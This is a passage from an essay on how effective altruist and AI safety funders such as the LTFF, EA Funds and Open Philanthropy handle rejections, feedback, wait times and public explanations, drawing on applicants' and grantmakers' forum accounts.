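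Other evidence from hiring suggests that lawsuits are very unlikely. A company that runs practice interviews for engineers spoke to labour lawyers and searched legal records. It found no case of an engineer suing a US company over constructive feedback after an interview, though it noted that out-of-court settlements are harder to trace. In the effective altruist discussion of hiring, a commenter warned that the phrase "we were looking for someone with more energy" had led to an age discrimination suit. A lawyer replied that honest feedback given with ordinary sensitivity carried minimal risk. Both could well be right, since such phrases are easy to avoid.

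Rejected applicants who receive an explanation are more likely to argue with it than to sue. Mergify's *Handling Candidate Rejection*, a software company's account of its own hiring, describes candidates who responded to detailed criticism of their code by defending every line. The main harm is lost time, which a funder can limit by saying in advance that it won't discuss the decision further.

Hiring is an imperfect guide to grantmaking. Explaining a rejection seems less likely to lead to a lawsuit in grantmaking, because much of the US discrimination law behind employers' caution covers employment and not grants, but it seems more likely to cause resentment. A TripleByte interviewer who wrote that a candidate used the debugger poorly was describing something both of them had seen. A grantmaker is predicting whether a new project will reduce the risk of a catastrophe, often without having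 met the person who would run it, so the applicant has far more to dispute. Engineers could also apply to many other employers, whereas a rejected AI safety researcher has only a handful of funders. That gives her more reason to be upset but also more reason to stay quiet, because she may need the same people's money next year. Public attacks might therefore be rare partly because applicants are afraid.

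A closer comparison is the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation, a British grantmaker that gives feedback to applicants it turns down. The foundation's *Acting on feedback*, which covers its work in 2025, reports a survey in which most unsuccessful applicants didn't find this feedback helpful and wanted to know specifically why they had failed. The foundation responded by looking for ways to improve its feedback and explaining its decisions more clearly on its website. The foundation would probably have started saying less if backlash had been a serious problem.

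### Open Philanthropy's retreat from public explanation

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky, who later co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, called it "mind-blowing arrogance" for large foundations to keep their reasoning private. Over the next ten years he came to accept much of the case for doing so.

By 2014 Open Philanthropy was no longer puzzled that foundations published so little. Weak or badly worded content could damage its reputation for reliability. Publishing its own results also meant publishing its grantees' results, and some write-ups took weeks or months to negotiate with the organisations they described. Another funder had said it kept its reasoning private because the reasoning wasn't up to academic standards and wouldn't look credible. Open Philanthropy still thought at this point that the benefits of publishing outweighed the drawbacks.

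Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Two blog posts on why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy had taken him more than 70 hours, plus time from many others, and gave only a broad outline of the argument. He also warned that opponents could use published plans to anticipate what grantees would do, that some might harass staff, and that the public might misread the funder's thinking. Work on AI could make the funder look alarmist and anti-technology to some people, and technology-obsessed and overconfident to others.

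Karnofsky's *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (2017) adds that the benefits had disappointed him. He could hardly think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed the organisation's views. Useful criticism came from a small number of well-informed people, most of whom already had some relationship with the staff. Some people quoted funders in bad faith to get attention, and many readers never corrected their first impression. He admitted a less flattering reason for his change of view, that he had valued openness more when he was an outsider who needed information. He thought this was part of the reason, but not the main part.

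His position was milder than this list suggests. In the comments he wrote that public discourse had been good for Open Philanthropy's reputation overall. He expected *careless* public writing to do harm, and being careful took a lot of time, so much of his argument about harm is also about staff time.

One reader objected that Karnofsky had mostly considered how publishing helped or hurt Open Philanthropy itself. As a funder becomes more expert, it learns less from publishing but other people learn more. Another reader said that Open Philanthropy's research had saved them months of work. The objection applies even more strongly to rejection letters. The applicant gets most of the benefit from these, so a funder that counts only what it learns itself will nearly always decide that explanations aren't worth writing.

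Karnofsky was writing about public explanations, mainly of grants that Open Philanthropy had made. A private letter to a rejected applicant doesn't reveal a grantee's political strategy to its opponents, and no grantee has to approve the wording. The recipient could publish the letter, and someone could then quote it in bad faith, but a hostile reader would find it much less interesting than a major funder's account of its strategy.

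Open Philanthropy has published less about individual grants since then, while continuing to endorse openness. Its *Our process for publishing grant pages* explained that it published almost all its grants because it valued "openness and information sharing", the terms Karnofsky had preferred to "transparency" in 2016. The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, returns to the older term, describing a "commitment to transparency" that staff try to balance against grantees' needs and practical considerations. It also says the funder used to write short summaries of most grants but stopped in mid-2025. The vast majority of grants still appear in the funder's databases.

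The funder has said much less about the people it turns down. In 2024 Open Philanthropy warned that it might not respond to unsolicited inquiries. Coefficient Giving's *RFP on Effective Giving*, a 2026 call for groups that raise money for charities, rules out individual feedback for declined organisations because of the expected number of applications. Coefficient Giving gave much the same reason in its AI governance call. None of these notices mentions distorted plans, confidential references or lawsuits. Perhaps the number of applications is reason enough, or perhaps staff would rather not tell applicants that they might react badly.

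## Applicants' accounts of unexplained rejections and unclear criteria

Rejected applicants have mostly described their experiences in forum posts and comments. Some received only a form letter, while others received several paragraphs of reasons but still couldn't tell what had decided the outcome.

### Form letters and one-sentence replies

Hamp had spent almost a year building a community as a volunteer and applied to EA Funds for a small exploratory grant. EA Funds sent a rejection that included a request to rate the experience. Hamp found the rejection "extremely demotivating". A part-time EA Funds grantmaker who hadn't reviewed the application replied with sympathy and linked to earlier notes on why grantmakers don't usually give feedback, but didn't explain the rejection. Another reader guessed that outsiders found Hamp's work hard to understand and that references might help.

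The founder of EA Romania, a national effective altruism group, wrote *Grantmakers should give more feedback* after a rejection by the EA Infrastructure Fund. The founder asked for details at the fund's office hours during a 2022 London conference, got a polite but unhelpful answer, and found that many others had the same complaint. By this account, the fund gave no feedback by default and one sentence on request.

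Van der Holst's 50 hours of work come to roughly 12 hours for each rejected proposal, far more than the hour or less that EA Funds estimated. He wrote that he understood why the funders didn't give feedback and didn't feel insulted, but he wasn't happy about the work he had put in.

### What AI safety organisations heard

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for AI safety legislation. It closed in 2025 after failing to raise more money, and its head published what five funders had told CAIP. Two of them, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures, are smaller than Open Philanthropy, which also supports AI safety.

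| Funder | What it told CAIP |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | It valued CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its political skills and lobbying record, and had an "especially high bar" for advocacy groups |
| Longview Philanthropy | CAIP was doing good work, but donors had more promising options than they could fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2024 | A form letter saying that it had too many applications to give feedback |
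| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Anonymous comments from evaluators, including one who was "mainly deferring to what DC people told me" |
| Macroscopic Ventures | It had consulted some advisers and decided against a grant |

Open Philanthropy's letter to CAIP gave a fairly clear reason, which was that the funder thought CAIP was better at developing policy than at lobbying. CAIP's head still objected that the letter gave no scores or benchmarks, so he couldn't tell how far CAIP had fallen short or how the funder compared a lobbying group with a research group.

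Other applicants had similar trouble with Open Philanthropy. Apart Research, which does AI safety research, said it had been "somewhat unlucky" with the depth of the funder's reviews and had missed the chance to respond to the funder's doubts. Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution, spent several weeks negotiating over an AI safety communications project before Open Philanthropy turned him down without a detailed explanation.

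AI Safety Camp's organisers published *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10* in December 2023 to seek between $58,000 and $313,000 for the next edition of the part-time training programme. The person who had evaluated the camp for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the LTFF was too busy to say much. His guess at his own reasons was that most of the camp's projects didn't interest him much. Open Philanthropy had also declined a brief 2023 application for money to replace FTX funding. One organiser, Remmelt Ellen, thought the camp didn't fit that funder's programmes and that his public criticism of the funder probably hadn't helped.

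### How much these accounts can show

These accounts come from a handful of posts that people chose to publish, so they are almost no evidence of how common such experiences are or what most applicants without a grant thought. An LTFF manager, commenting on *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, put the fund's 2023 totals at roughly 911 applications and 196 grants. That leaves around 700 applications without a grant, though applicants withdrew some and the fund referred others elsewhere.

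Angry applicants are more likely to post publicly, but those who expect to need the same funders again have a reason to keep quiet. JJ Hepburn, who ran the field-building organisation AI Safety Support, heard from several unhappy applicants after he announced its closure. According to Hepburn's quick takes, at least one had drafted a post about the experience but wasn't comfortable publishing it.

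Applicants' accounts are good evidence of what funders send, especially when they reproduce the letters in full, but they don't reliably show that a rejection was a mistake, because applicants rarely know how strong the competing proposals were. The accounts also can't show whether the missing explanation or the rejection itself caused the harm an applicant describes, since that would require comparing similar rejected applicants who did and didn't get reasons.

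### The idea, the person, the budget or the fund's finances

Applicants who get no reason for a rejection can't tell whether the grantmakers disliked the idea, doubted the person, thought the budget was too high or simply ran short of money. Published criteria help only a little. Open Philanthropy listed six considerations for AI governance grants, but said it weighed them "holistically". CAIP's head could match his rejection letter to at most three of the six.

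He also asked an LTFF manager whether the fund had formal criteria. The manager answered "of course not", and said the fund deliberately chose people with different principles. The manager's own principles were spread across many forum comments, which would be "kind of a pain to stitch together". A fund like this can't honestly publish one set of criteria. It could publish each manager's views, but applicants still wouldn't know whose views mattered, because they didn't know who would assess them.

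The LTFF's funding threshold has also risen, from a historical range of 2.0 to 2.5 on its scale to 2.9 later. The researcher whose deception project averaged 2.33 might therefore have got a grant in an earlier year but not in a later one. Hepburn pointed out that applicants have trouble recognising that the threshold has changed when they see that a similar project was funded a year earlier.

Funders sometimes reject applicants because of how their earlier grants went. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Zhang's 2023 list of problems that outsiders often can't see, includes promising applications from people whose earlier grants had produced mediocre results. Zhang thought this was perhaps the most common reason for rejection on the list. These applicants may well believe that their earlier grants went fine. Hepburn described a person who received a year's funding,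 applied for a second year and was rejected. He wrote that it felt to that person like "I got fired by someone I have never met".

AI Safety Support ran out of funds while waiting for a decision from the LTFF, which had not disclosed that it was short of money itself. In the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, Hepburn recalled talking to a donor who could have paid for a year of the organisation's work. The donor hesitated because the LTFF hadn't decided, and assumed that the fund had plenty of money but had concerns about the organisation. Hepburn learned that the LTFF was low on funds a few days after announcing the closure. He thought that knowing this earlier could have helped him persuade the donor, and helped the LTFF raise money too. The donor might still have declined, but the LTFF could have disclosed its shortage in one sentence, without giving any judgement of the applicant.

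### Rumours that a fund "doesn't fund" something

When several people in one area get unexplained rejections, others may conclude that the fund avoids the area. Zhang thought such rumours about the LTFF were rarely correct, except for traditional charities outside the fund's long-term focus and areas that another effective altruist funder covered very well. He said the fund looked less interested in some areas than it was because it lacked suitable applicants, nobody had applied, or every grantee had asked to stay private. He told people not to hold back just because the fund had rejected others in their area.

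Rumours about Open Philanthropy were harder to dismiss. Soon after the November 2024 US elections, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, tried to correct several misconceptions about what it funded in *lukeprog's quick takes*. When a reader asked about right-of-centre policy work, he confirmed that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, had said it wasn't the right funder for some of this work. He called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy", but said they were far from a ban on anything even slightly right of centre. He still encouraged people to apply, because Open Philanthropy could recommend projects to other donors and was short of good proposals, not money.

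Habryka replied that most readers of the original post would have concluded that Good Ventures had no such reluctance. The rumour seems to have been exaggerated but partly true, so Zhang's reassurance is hard to extend beyond the LTFF. Applicants can't tell whether a donor avoids an area or has so far received only weak proposals in it.

Hepburn described how a false conclusion of this kind can spread. A fund rejects Project A because it worries that a mediocre version would crowd out a better one. Someone planning the better version, Project B, hears that A couldn't get money, concludes that funders don't want this kind of project, and never applies. The rejection prevents the project the fund was hoping for, and without an application from B, the fund doesn't find out.

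### What people do without a reason

A commenter on *Grantmakers should give more feedback* compared applying to searching a "very dark space". Applicants don't know whether they are close to the bar, so they can't tell when to give up, how much effort to put into a backup plan, or whether to make small or large changes. They may keep the flaw that caused the rejection and rewrite the parts that grantmakers liked. Even a little information can help. Another commenter recalled a message from the Survival and Flourishing Fund saying, roughly, that the application wasn't close enough to the top of the rejected applications to get detailed feedback. The commenter gave up on that version of the project and still thinks that was the right decision.

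When funders don't explain a rejection, other people also guess why. After the organisers warned in January 2024 that *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one reader put the chance that funders had declined it for a good reason at over 30%. The reader asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp, then began to make it by questioning the camp's recent research output and Ellen's judgement. A former participant who had donated €5,000 replied that a rejection was weak evidence of a bad project, because he hadn't found AI safety funders very competent. The funders might have settled the disagreement by explaining their decision publicly, though this could also have embarrassed the organisers.

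The most serious harm that applicants describe is that people leave their projects or the field. Some of those who contacted Hepburn had won grants more than once, but left after bad experiences led them not to reapply. He decided to close AI Safety Support partly because he didn't want to be an applicant again. A therapist who works with effective altruists has seen people burn out after repeated rejections from jobs and grants, and thinks that a lack of feedback can add confusion and despair. These reports make it likely that some people leave partly because of a lack of feedback. But Hepburn didn't say what the bad experiences were, and his own complaints were mostly about late decisions and uncertainty. Some people would probably have left after any rejection, however well explained.

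### Who can ask in person

Applicants who know grantmakers can sometimes get explanations that others don't. Van der Holst later received feedback at an effective altruism conference, including from some of the people who had rejected him. CAIP's head got nothing specific from the LTFF's form letter, but in a conversation in April 2025, one of the fund's managers objected that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that could wipe out humanity. CAIP's head answered with three recent articles that he thought disproved this, and the manager didn't address them.

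Access to funders doesn't always help applicants. It didn't help the founder of EA Romania at the office hours, and the head of CAIP couldn't get specific criticisms from an LTFF manager who had worked at CAIP until February 2024.

A reader of Zhang's post suggested meeting grantmakers at conferences, but another reader said he didn't want unhappy applicants to ambush him or future applicants to "network their way into a more favourable decision". Some people recommend asking well-informed friends instead. Commenters on *Grantmakers should give more feedback* answered that most people have no such friends, and that even the founder of a national group didn't know what grantmakers wanted. Hepburn noticed that people in Berkeley, where much of the field is based, sometimes had very different expectations and experiences of funding from people elsewhere.

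AI Safety Camp's organisers blamed their lack of funding partly on having spent little time networking with funders. This is their guess, and nobody has shown that well-connected applicants do better than equally good strangers. Knowing an applicant can help a grantmaker judge the work. Zhang argued that conflicts of interest are unavoidable in such a small field because the people with the closest ties often know the most. He said he would definitely withdraw from decisions about a romantic partner and probably from those about a close friend, and that he tried not to become too friendly with grantees.

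The LTFF took some steps to reduce this advantage. A manager of an early team said the fund had chosen the team's members to have separate social networks, and that only one of them lived in the Bay Area full-time. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) says people could apply to the fund at any time "without needing an introduction", and expects the fund's successor to offer roughly the same. An open form lets strangers apply on nearly equal terms, but it doesn't make them as likely as connected applicants to learn why they were rejected.

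### Do funders owe applicants reasons?

The founder of EA Romania argues that rejecting applicants without giving reasons risks seeming disrespectful to people who have spent time and energy planning a project. Hamp's sympathisers felt this too, and one said the rejection implied that the applicant's time and development were worth much less than the grantmaker's.

Zhang accepts part of this. He calls feedback a "basic sign of respect", and he was sad that people trying hard to improve the future didn't get the careful consideration they in some sense deserved. But he thinks the people and other beings the grants are meant to help are what ultimately matter, not the feelings of applicants or grantmakers. He thinks it would be wrong to give up better grants for "a vague sense of procedural justice". He was writing about how long to spend judging each application, but the argument applies equally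 to explaining the result.

His reply counts against the claim that applicants deserve reasons whatever the cost, but it doesn't answer the founder's other argument, which is also about consequences. The founder thinks that encouraging everyone to apply, hiding the odds and then giving no reasons creates resentment that weakens the whole movement. If good people leave, the people the grants are meant to help also lose out. But as a critic in the comments pointed out, the founder didn't estimate how large this effect is or what it would cost to prevent.

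Zhang acknowledges that some funders could specialise in fair procedures if applicants strongly preferred them. That would work better if applicants had more funders to choose from.

A more modest claim is that funders owe applicants effort in proportion to the effort they ask for. A recruiter in the effective altruism community suggested that an employer who sets a two-hour unpaid test should spend at least five minutes on feedback. At that rate, someone who spent an hour on an LTFF application would get two and a half minutes. The fund rejected roughly 20 people a month after a real evaluation, so this would take about 50 minutes a month, and Zhang's objection has little force. But two and a half minutes is only enough to write a sentence or so, and less if the grantmaker has to word it carefully. The founder of EA Romania received one sentence of feedback and felt that it wasn't enough.

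## Slow decisions, missed dates and silence

Applicants who get a form rejection know to look for money elsewhere, but some applicants to EA Funds waited months for any answer. The most detailed public account comes from Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with effective altruists. He applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which shared management with the LTFF.

### Twenty weeks at the EA Infrastructure Fund

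On 20 October 2023 Ivanov applied for a small grant to treat people who couldn't afford therapy. He gave 24 November as a hard deadline, and according to an automatic reply he could expect a decision before then. A therapist can't drop clients at short notice, so he paused taking new ones in case he got the grant.

The deadline passed without word from the fund. On 5 December Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, apologised and assured Ivanov of an update "within the next few days", but none came. On 18 December Parikh wrote that he expected to give a decision that week, but he didn't. On 30 January he wrote that the fund was interested in a grant on slightly different terms, subject to legal review. Ivanov took this as a yes, so he stopped taking new clients completely and made promises to other people.

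Ivanov then sent several emails asking what to do next, and Parikh replied only after another manager asked him to. On 23 February, Parikh said he still had to ask lawyers whether the fund could pay for the project, and promised an update within two weeks. On 8 March, after 35 emails to three fund managers, Ivanov published his story. He said the wait had cost him money, damaged his reputation and affected his mental health.

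Parikh apologised for the poor communication and said he should have been more realistic about timing, but he disputed parts of the account. He said he had mostly stated aims rather than firm commitments. He also said the fund had rejected the original proposal in January, because he doubted it could show the public benefit the law required, and had then offered to explore another version. He had written on 4 March to say this version was legally difficult. He later added that a plain rejection would have been better, even if it had lowered Ivanov's chance of getting money.

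Tom Barnes, the manager who investigated the application, also apologised. He said he made an initial decision on 20 November and a final recommendation on 30 November, so the evaluation took 41 of the 140 days between the application and Ivanov's post. For the next 61 days, Ivanov didn't know what the recommendation was. Barnes said the fund had gone from five part-time managers in the summer of 2023 to just himself, with Parikh as acting chair. He doubted that the two of them together had worked the equivalent of more than a quarter of a full-time job over the previous three months.

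Some commenters thought Ivanov had taken too big a risk. One compared him to a professor who resigns because another university has expressed interest. Another replied that Ivanov had few good options, because dropping patients once the grant arrived would have been unethical and applicants often feel they must start at once. The first commenter suggested that applicants write a start date into the proposal, such as a set number of months after approval.

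Others argued about wording. One commenter pointed out that Parikh's message of 5 December was a commitment, while the one of 18 December was only a prediction. But someone who hears "this week" will reasonably assume the answer won't take another six weeks. Ivanov did read too much into the January email, but the fund had many chances to correct him, and Parikh said he regretted not finding out how the uncertainty was affecting Ivanov.

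Several people in the same discussion reported similar waits. One had waited four months to hear from the LTFF, which didn't respond to emails, and knew a couple of others with the same problem. Another waited just under three months for an answer from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which had asked for information already in the application. Parikh replied that applicants caused some delays because they could take many weeks to answer short questions.

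Hepburn's organisation ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF. In *Uncommon career advice*, he describes losing sleep over when he could politely send another follow-up, because he didn't want to seem pushy to the person deciding whether he would keep his job.

### What the averages hide

EA Funds once promised on its website to make a decision within six weeks, and typically in three. By September 2023 it had changed this to eight weeks, and typically four. Bergal reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, though she called that figure very unstable.

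A few very late decisions can produce this gap. Suppose a fund answers ten applications after 14, 18, 21, 25, 28, 30, 33, 36, 150 and 185 days. The median is 29 days and the mean is 54, matching the LTFF's. Without the two late decisions, the mean would be 26. Most of these applicants would call the fund reasonably quick, but two would have had an experience like Ivanov's.

Hepburn thinks publishing average wait times makes the wait worse. If the average is N days and an applicant has waited N+5, they still don't know whether the answer will come tomorrow or in another N days. He compares it to a taxi app that shows the worldwide average wait instead of a map with your driver on it.

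The invented example supports him. On day 40, only the two applicants whose answers will take 150 and 185 days are still waiting, and they have an average of about 128 days left. Going by the published figures, they would expect an answer any day now. Real waits don't divide this neatly, but whenever a fund has a few extremely late cases, an applicant who is already overdue should expect a longer remaining wait than the average suggests.

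Parikh gave newer figures in reply to Ivanov's post, covering all of EA Funds:

| Applications made in the last | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 23 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 25 days | 20 days |

These figures look much better than the LTFF's earlier numbers, but the method favours the fund. An application made in the last 30 days can't yet have taken more than 30 days. Ivanov's application was about 140 days old, so it fell outside all three windows. The figures also included applications that were still open and counted a withdrawal as a decision. Parikh checked open and closed applications separately and found differences of up to ten days, which he considered small, though ten days is half the median. He thought slow processing caused at most 5% of withdrawals.

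Parikh also reported that applicants, on an anonymous feedback form, rated the process 4.67 out of 5 overall, processing time 4.58, evaluation time 4.3 and communication with evaluators 4.7. When asked what share of applicants had filled in the form, he didn't have the figure. The fund asked at least some rejected applicants for feedback, since Hamp's rejection included a request for a rating. But new grantees are probably more willing to respond than people who received a form rejection, and applicants still waiting for a decision may not have received the form. Parikh said that missed emails and miscommunication caused most of the bad experiences and were hard to capture in statistics.

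### Why decisions were late

The LTFF made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. Bergal thought the fund's structure couldn't handle the increase. Its managers had other jobs and no boss at the fund to hold them to deadlines. Under the old system they could plan for a few busy weeks in each round, but rolling applications gave them a constant stream of separate deadlines.

Bergal had become a bottleneck because she assigned applications, tracked the dates and checked most decisions. Managers left often, and new ones needed more of her time than experienced ones. After FTX collapsed, the fund received more applications, and each decision was harder because less money was available.

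When the Long-Term Future Fund took questions in September 2023, Zhang said the median wait was about a month and the mean about two. He added that the shortage of money was causing delays. The fund was holding applications that would have passed its old bar but not its new one, in the hope that donations would arrive, so some applicants could wait a long time because the managers liked their projects. The fund was also trying to pass some of these applications to other funders.

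One critic in that discussion called the malfunctioning "severe", pointing out that the fund still promised an answer within eight weeks on its website. A manager replied that the fund would have handled the basics well enough if its volume hadn't grown about fivefold. The critic accepted that such a surge could cause serious disorder, but another commenter thought it could excuse only a couple of months of disorder, not eight months to two years. The surge doesn't excuse leaving the eight-week promise on the website, because correcting it needed almost no staff time. Zhang apologised and said he had thought the fund had already corrected the promise everywhere.

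Legal work delayed some grants even after the managers had decided. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing lead says many grants he was excited about took disproportionate time for legal or reputational reasons. His examples include grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy advocacy. The LTFF's openness to unusual applicants, one of its main attractions, therefore delayed some of its answers.

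### The 2025 merger and what followed

EA Funds hoped to become more reliable by joining the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups. Both belonged to Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity that was winding down. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* reports that EA Funds had an eight-figure turnover but only two full-time employees. CEA could provide finance, legal and operations staff.

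In the short term, the change made applicants wait longer. EA Funds (2025) announced that it would pause grant processing from 1 June to 31 July, and that it wouldn't process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August. When one applicant asked what "process" meant, staff said that managers would keep evaluating applications, but the checks and payments that follow a recommendation would stop. They couldn't tell her how likely she was to hear back by mid-August.

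After the pause, the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund prioritized US nonprofits and UK-registered charities, which EA Funds attributed to operational reasons. Someone who applied on 10 May would have waited 83 days for processing to resume. Individual applicants, such as independent AI safety researchers, would then have joined the slower queue.

The pause was meant to help EA Funds and CEA leave Effective Ventures. The two merged on schedule on 1 July 2025, but their departure was delayed. In *Building sustainable momentum*, Zach and Oscar (2026) set a new target of early to mid-2026 and described both funds as in "maintenance mode" until CEA hired leaders for them.

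The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF in August 2026, has a full-time team and says quick, reliable replies are one of its top priorities. At launch, EA Funds declined to give numbers "before we can stand behind them", warned that early replies would be slower, and promised a first report on its performance before the end of the year. A date would be more useful to applicants, but this is better than repeating "21 days". Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says it is too early to judge what full-time leadership will change.

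### How long other funders take

EA Funds has objected to being singled out for slowness, replying in the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* that other grantmakers are as slow or slower. It cited Abraham Rowe, an experienced nonprofit fundraiser, who guessed that traditional funders take three to six months on average and that a funder that answers in one month is faster than at least 95% of them.

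| Funder | Reported wait | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF | Median 29 days, mean 54 | The fund's records, for different periods |
| Open Philanthropy, a team making many small grants | Most decisions within 3 months | Its application form |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About 5 months, and 2–3 months in earlier years | One applicant's account |
| Manifund | No figure, but probably faster than the LTFF | An LTFF manager's opinion |
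| Traditional nonprofit funders | 3–6 months | Rowe's guess |

The evidence is thin, and the table mixes records with promises and impressions, but it suggests that the LTFF typically decided quickly. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought a small project would take much less than the three months stated on the form, but Habryka had heard from several Open Philanthropy grantees who struggled to get timely replies. Manifund's staff place a very high value on speed because a grantee who hears a month sooner can often start a month sooner.

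Applicants had more reason to complain about the LTFF's missed dates than about its average speed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round also takes about five months from deadline to results, but its applicants knew that when they applied and could plan around it.

### What would help someone who is waiting

Hepburn argues that certainty matters more than speed. He would rather expect an answer in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 days and get it in 35. This is probably true for applicants with savings or another job, but someone about to run out of money needs the grant itself. They would mainly learn from a reliable date three months away that they should look elsewhere.

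Without reliable dates, applicants have to protect themselves financially against delays. One commenter on Ivanov's post suggested saving a year of living costs before applying, then adding six months of those costs to the budget to cover the gaps between grants. If the researcher studying deception needs $4,000 a month to live on, this would add $24,000 to her $30,000 request. Funders would be paying for their own delays, and people without savings might never apply.

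Reporting percentiles would fix many of the problems with averages. A fund could say, for example, that it decides half of applications within three weeks and 75% within twelve. One commenter proposed counting only applications made at least three months ago and stating how many still had no answer. Parikh thought this was reasonable, although he had warned that keeping such statistics up to date could take a lot of work. If Ivanov had seen in October that one applicant in twenty waited five months, he might have kept taking clients, but he still wouldn't have known in January where his own application stood.

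Another commenter suggested checking every two weeks for applications older than about twice the median wait. With a median of 20 days, this would have flagged Ivanov's application on day 40 and about seven more times before he published. Parikh said the fund already did some of this, and the LTFF also had automatic deadline reminders. Such checks can find an application hidden by a software bug, but they help much less when staff already know they are late, as Parikh did. Zhang observed that ignoring the first deadline makes it a lot easier to ignore the next. He wanted to clear the backlog and then make specific people responsible for their colleagues' deadlines.

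An honest message at the end of November would probably have helped Ivanov most. The fund could have told him that it wanted to change the terms, that lawyers would have to review them, that this might take months, and that he should carry on as if the answer were no. Such a message takes a few minutes to write and avoids most of the trouble with explaining rejections, because the fund can give a timeline without criticising anyone or revealing what a referee said.

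Parikh and Zhang agreed that the LTFF should set more accurate expectations, but thought this would have raised its impact by no more than 10%, and gave that as a reason not to judge the fund too harshly. But the fund was granting about $9 million a year, so even a 1% improvement would have been worth roughly $90,000 in grants, a large gain for the work of rewriting a web page and sending some emails.

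### Fixed rounds or rolling applications

Hepburn would go further and bring back fixed rounds. The fund he imagines would take both applications and donations for 90 days, then decide by a date so generous that meeting it would be "embarrassingly achievable". Because it would know its budget and its pool of applicants, it wouldn't have to keep a good project waiting while hoping for more money, as the LTFF did. It could also tell everyone how much applicants had asked for and how much it had granted, so rejected applicants would know if a shortage of money had played a part.

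A fund manager replied that a good share of the LTFF's most valuable grants needed very quick answers. Applications also vary widely in how long they take to assess. Assessing applications in rounds makes the easy ones wait for no reason and forces the fund to reject promising but difficult ones when time runs out. Hepburn accepted that his fund would fail these applicants and thought other funders should serve them. That division of labour is reasonable if such funders exist, but there are few of them.

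Rounds would also lengthen the typical wait. If a fund accepts applications for 90 days and decides 30 days after closing, applicants wait between 30 and 120 days. The average is 75 days if applications arrive evenly, compared with the LTFF's mean of 54. Nobody would wait five months, though, if the fund kept to its date. Even then, Ivanov would have had to wait for the legal review, which came after the managers had made their recommendation.

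Bergal said in September 2023 that the LTFF should return to rounds if it couldn't hire more full-time staff within a few months, in particular a full-time chair. It still had no full-time chair in early 2026, and it kept taking applications at any time until it closed. She traced much of the delay to part-time managers juggling separate deadlines, so returning to rounds would probably have been better.

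Some funders combine the two systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs rounds but also offers "speculation grants", which individual evaluators can award quickly on their own authority. Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme run by Habryka's organisation, did the same. Habryka recalled that it told every applicant within two weeks whether they would get a speculation grant, and announced the main decisions on the deadline or a week or two after it. Hepburn remembered longer delays but thought the programme had communicated much better than the LTFF. Lightspeed distributed about $10 million, and Habryka estimated that running it again would cost around $500,000 a year.

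His newer platform, Lightcone Commons, takes applications at any time and plans to allocate money roughly every three months. It has imported almost all the LTFF applications that applicants agreed to share, so some people who applied under the old rolling system are now waiting for the end of a round.

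## Publishing reasons for all applicants at once

Unlike individual feedback, a public explanation takes the same time to write however many applicants read it. If a manager spent 20 hours on a text that helped 700 rejected applicants, it would take less than two minutes per person. Funders have published several kinds of general explanation, often for donors as much as for applicants.

### What a payout report could teach

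The LTFF explained its decisions publicly mainly through payout reports, which listed the grants made in a period. In the April 2019 report, the manager who was most excited about a grant usually wrote the case for it. Oliver Habryka wrote 14 detailed cases, in which he tried to give his real reasons even where another argument would have been easier to defend in public.

One of these grants went to a third-year computer science PhD student who was supporting himself by teaching and wanted more time for AI safety. He worked on impact measures, which are mathematical ways of limiting how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka thought this work was very unlikely to bring much progress on what he saw as the core problems, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. But he liked how the student had gone about it, and other researchers he trusted were excited about the results.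 He thought he wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one, without their endorsement.

A rejected applicant could learn from this that Habryka would fund a research direction he doubted if the researcher impressed him, and that support from people he trusted could outweigh his own opinion. She might ask an established researcher to vouch for her next time, but she still wouldn't know whether her first application was rejected for lack of endorsements.

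Habryka also offered public feedback to rejected applicants who asked for it in the comments under the report. He promised about seven others direct feedback because he thought it would be particularly valuable to them, and planned to ask whether he could publish it. When a reader asked for a list of runners-up, he said he wasn't comfortable naming rejected applicants without checking with them first. He suggested future application forms could include a checkbox for this.

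### Why the reports got shorter

One commenter found the 2019 report more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for publishing its reasoning. But the commenter worried that Habryka now had to defend all 14 cases against nitpicking, uncharitable and sometimes rude comments, which gave him a strong reason not to write such a report again. A fund that published only names and amounts would have given critics much less to attack. Another reader thought that harsh attacks on individual grants would make it harder to recruit and keep managers.

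Habryka was happy with the reception and thought the discussions had gone well. The hostility may have discouraged other managers, but the fund gave different reasons for the changes that followed.

In 2021 the LTFF made public reports optional for grantees and showed them what it planned to publish about them, according to *July 2021*, a payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. The report still included some candid doubts. Evan Hubinger, one of the managers, called a $100,000 grant "quite marginal" because the recipient would do less AI work at a major research laboratory while he took a PhD at a university with little name recognition. Hubinger also admitted that he had only a weak case for a $10,000 competition to improve measures of happiness, and said he was deferring to the applicant on the strength of his track record. Applicants could tell from these comments roughly where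 the bar was, and that a good record could make up for a weak argument.

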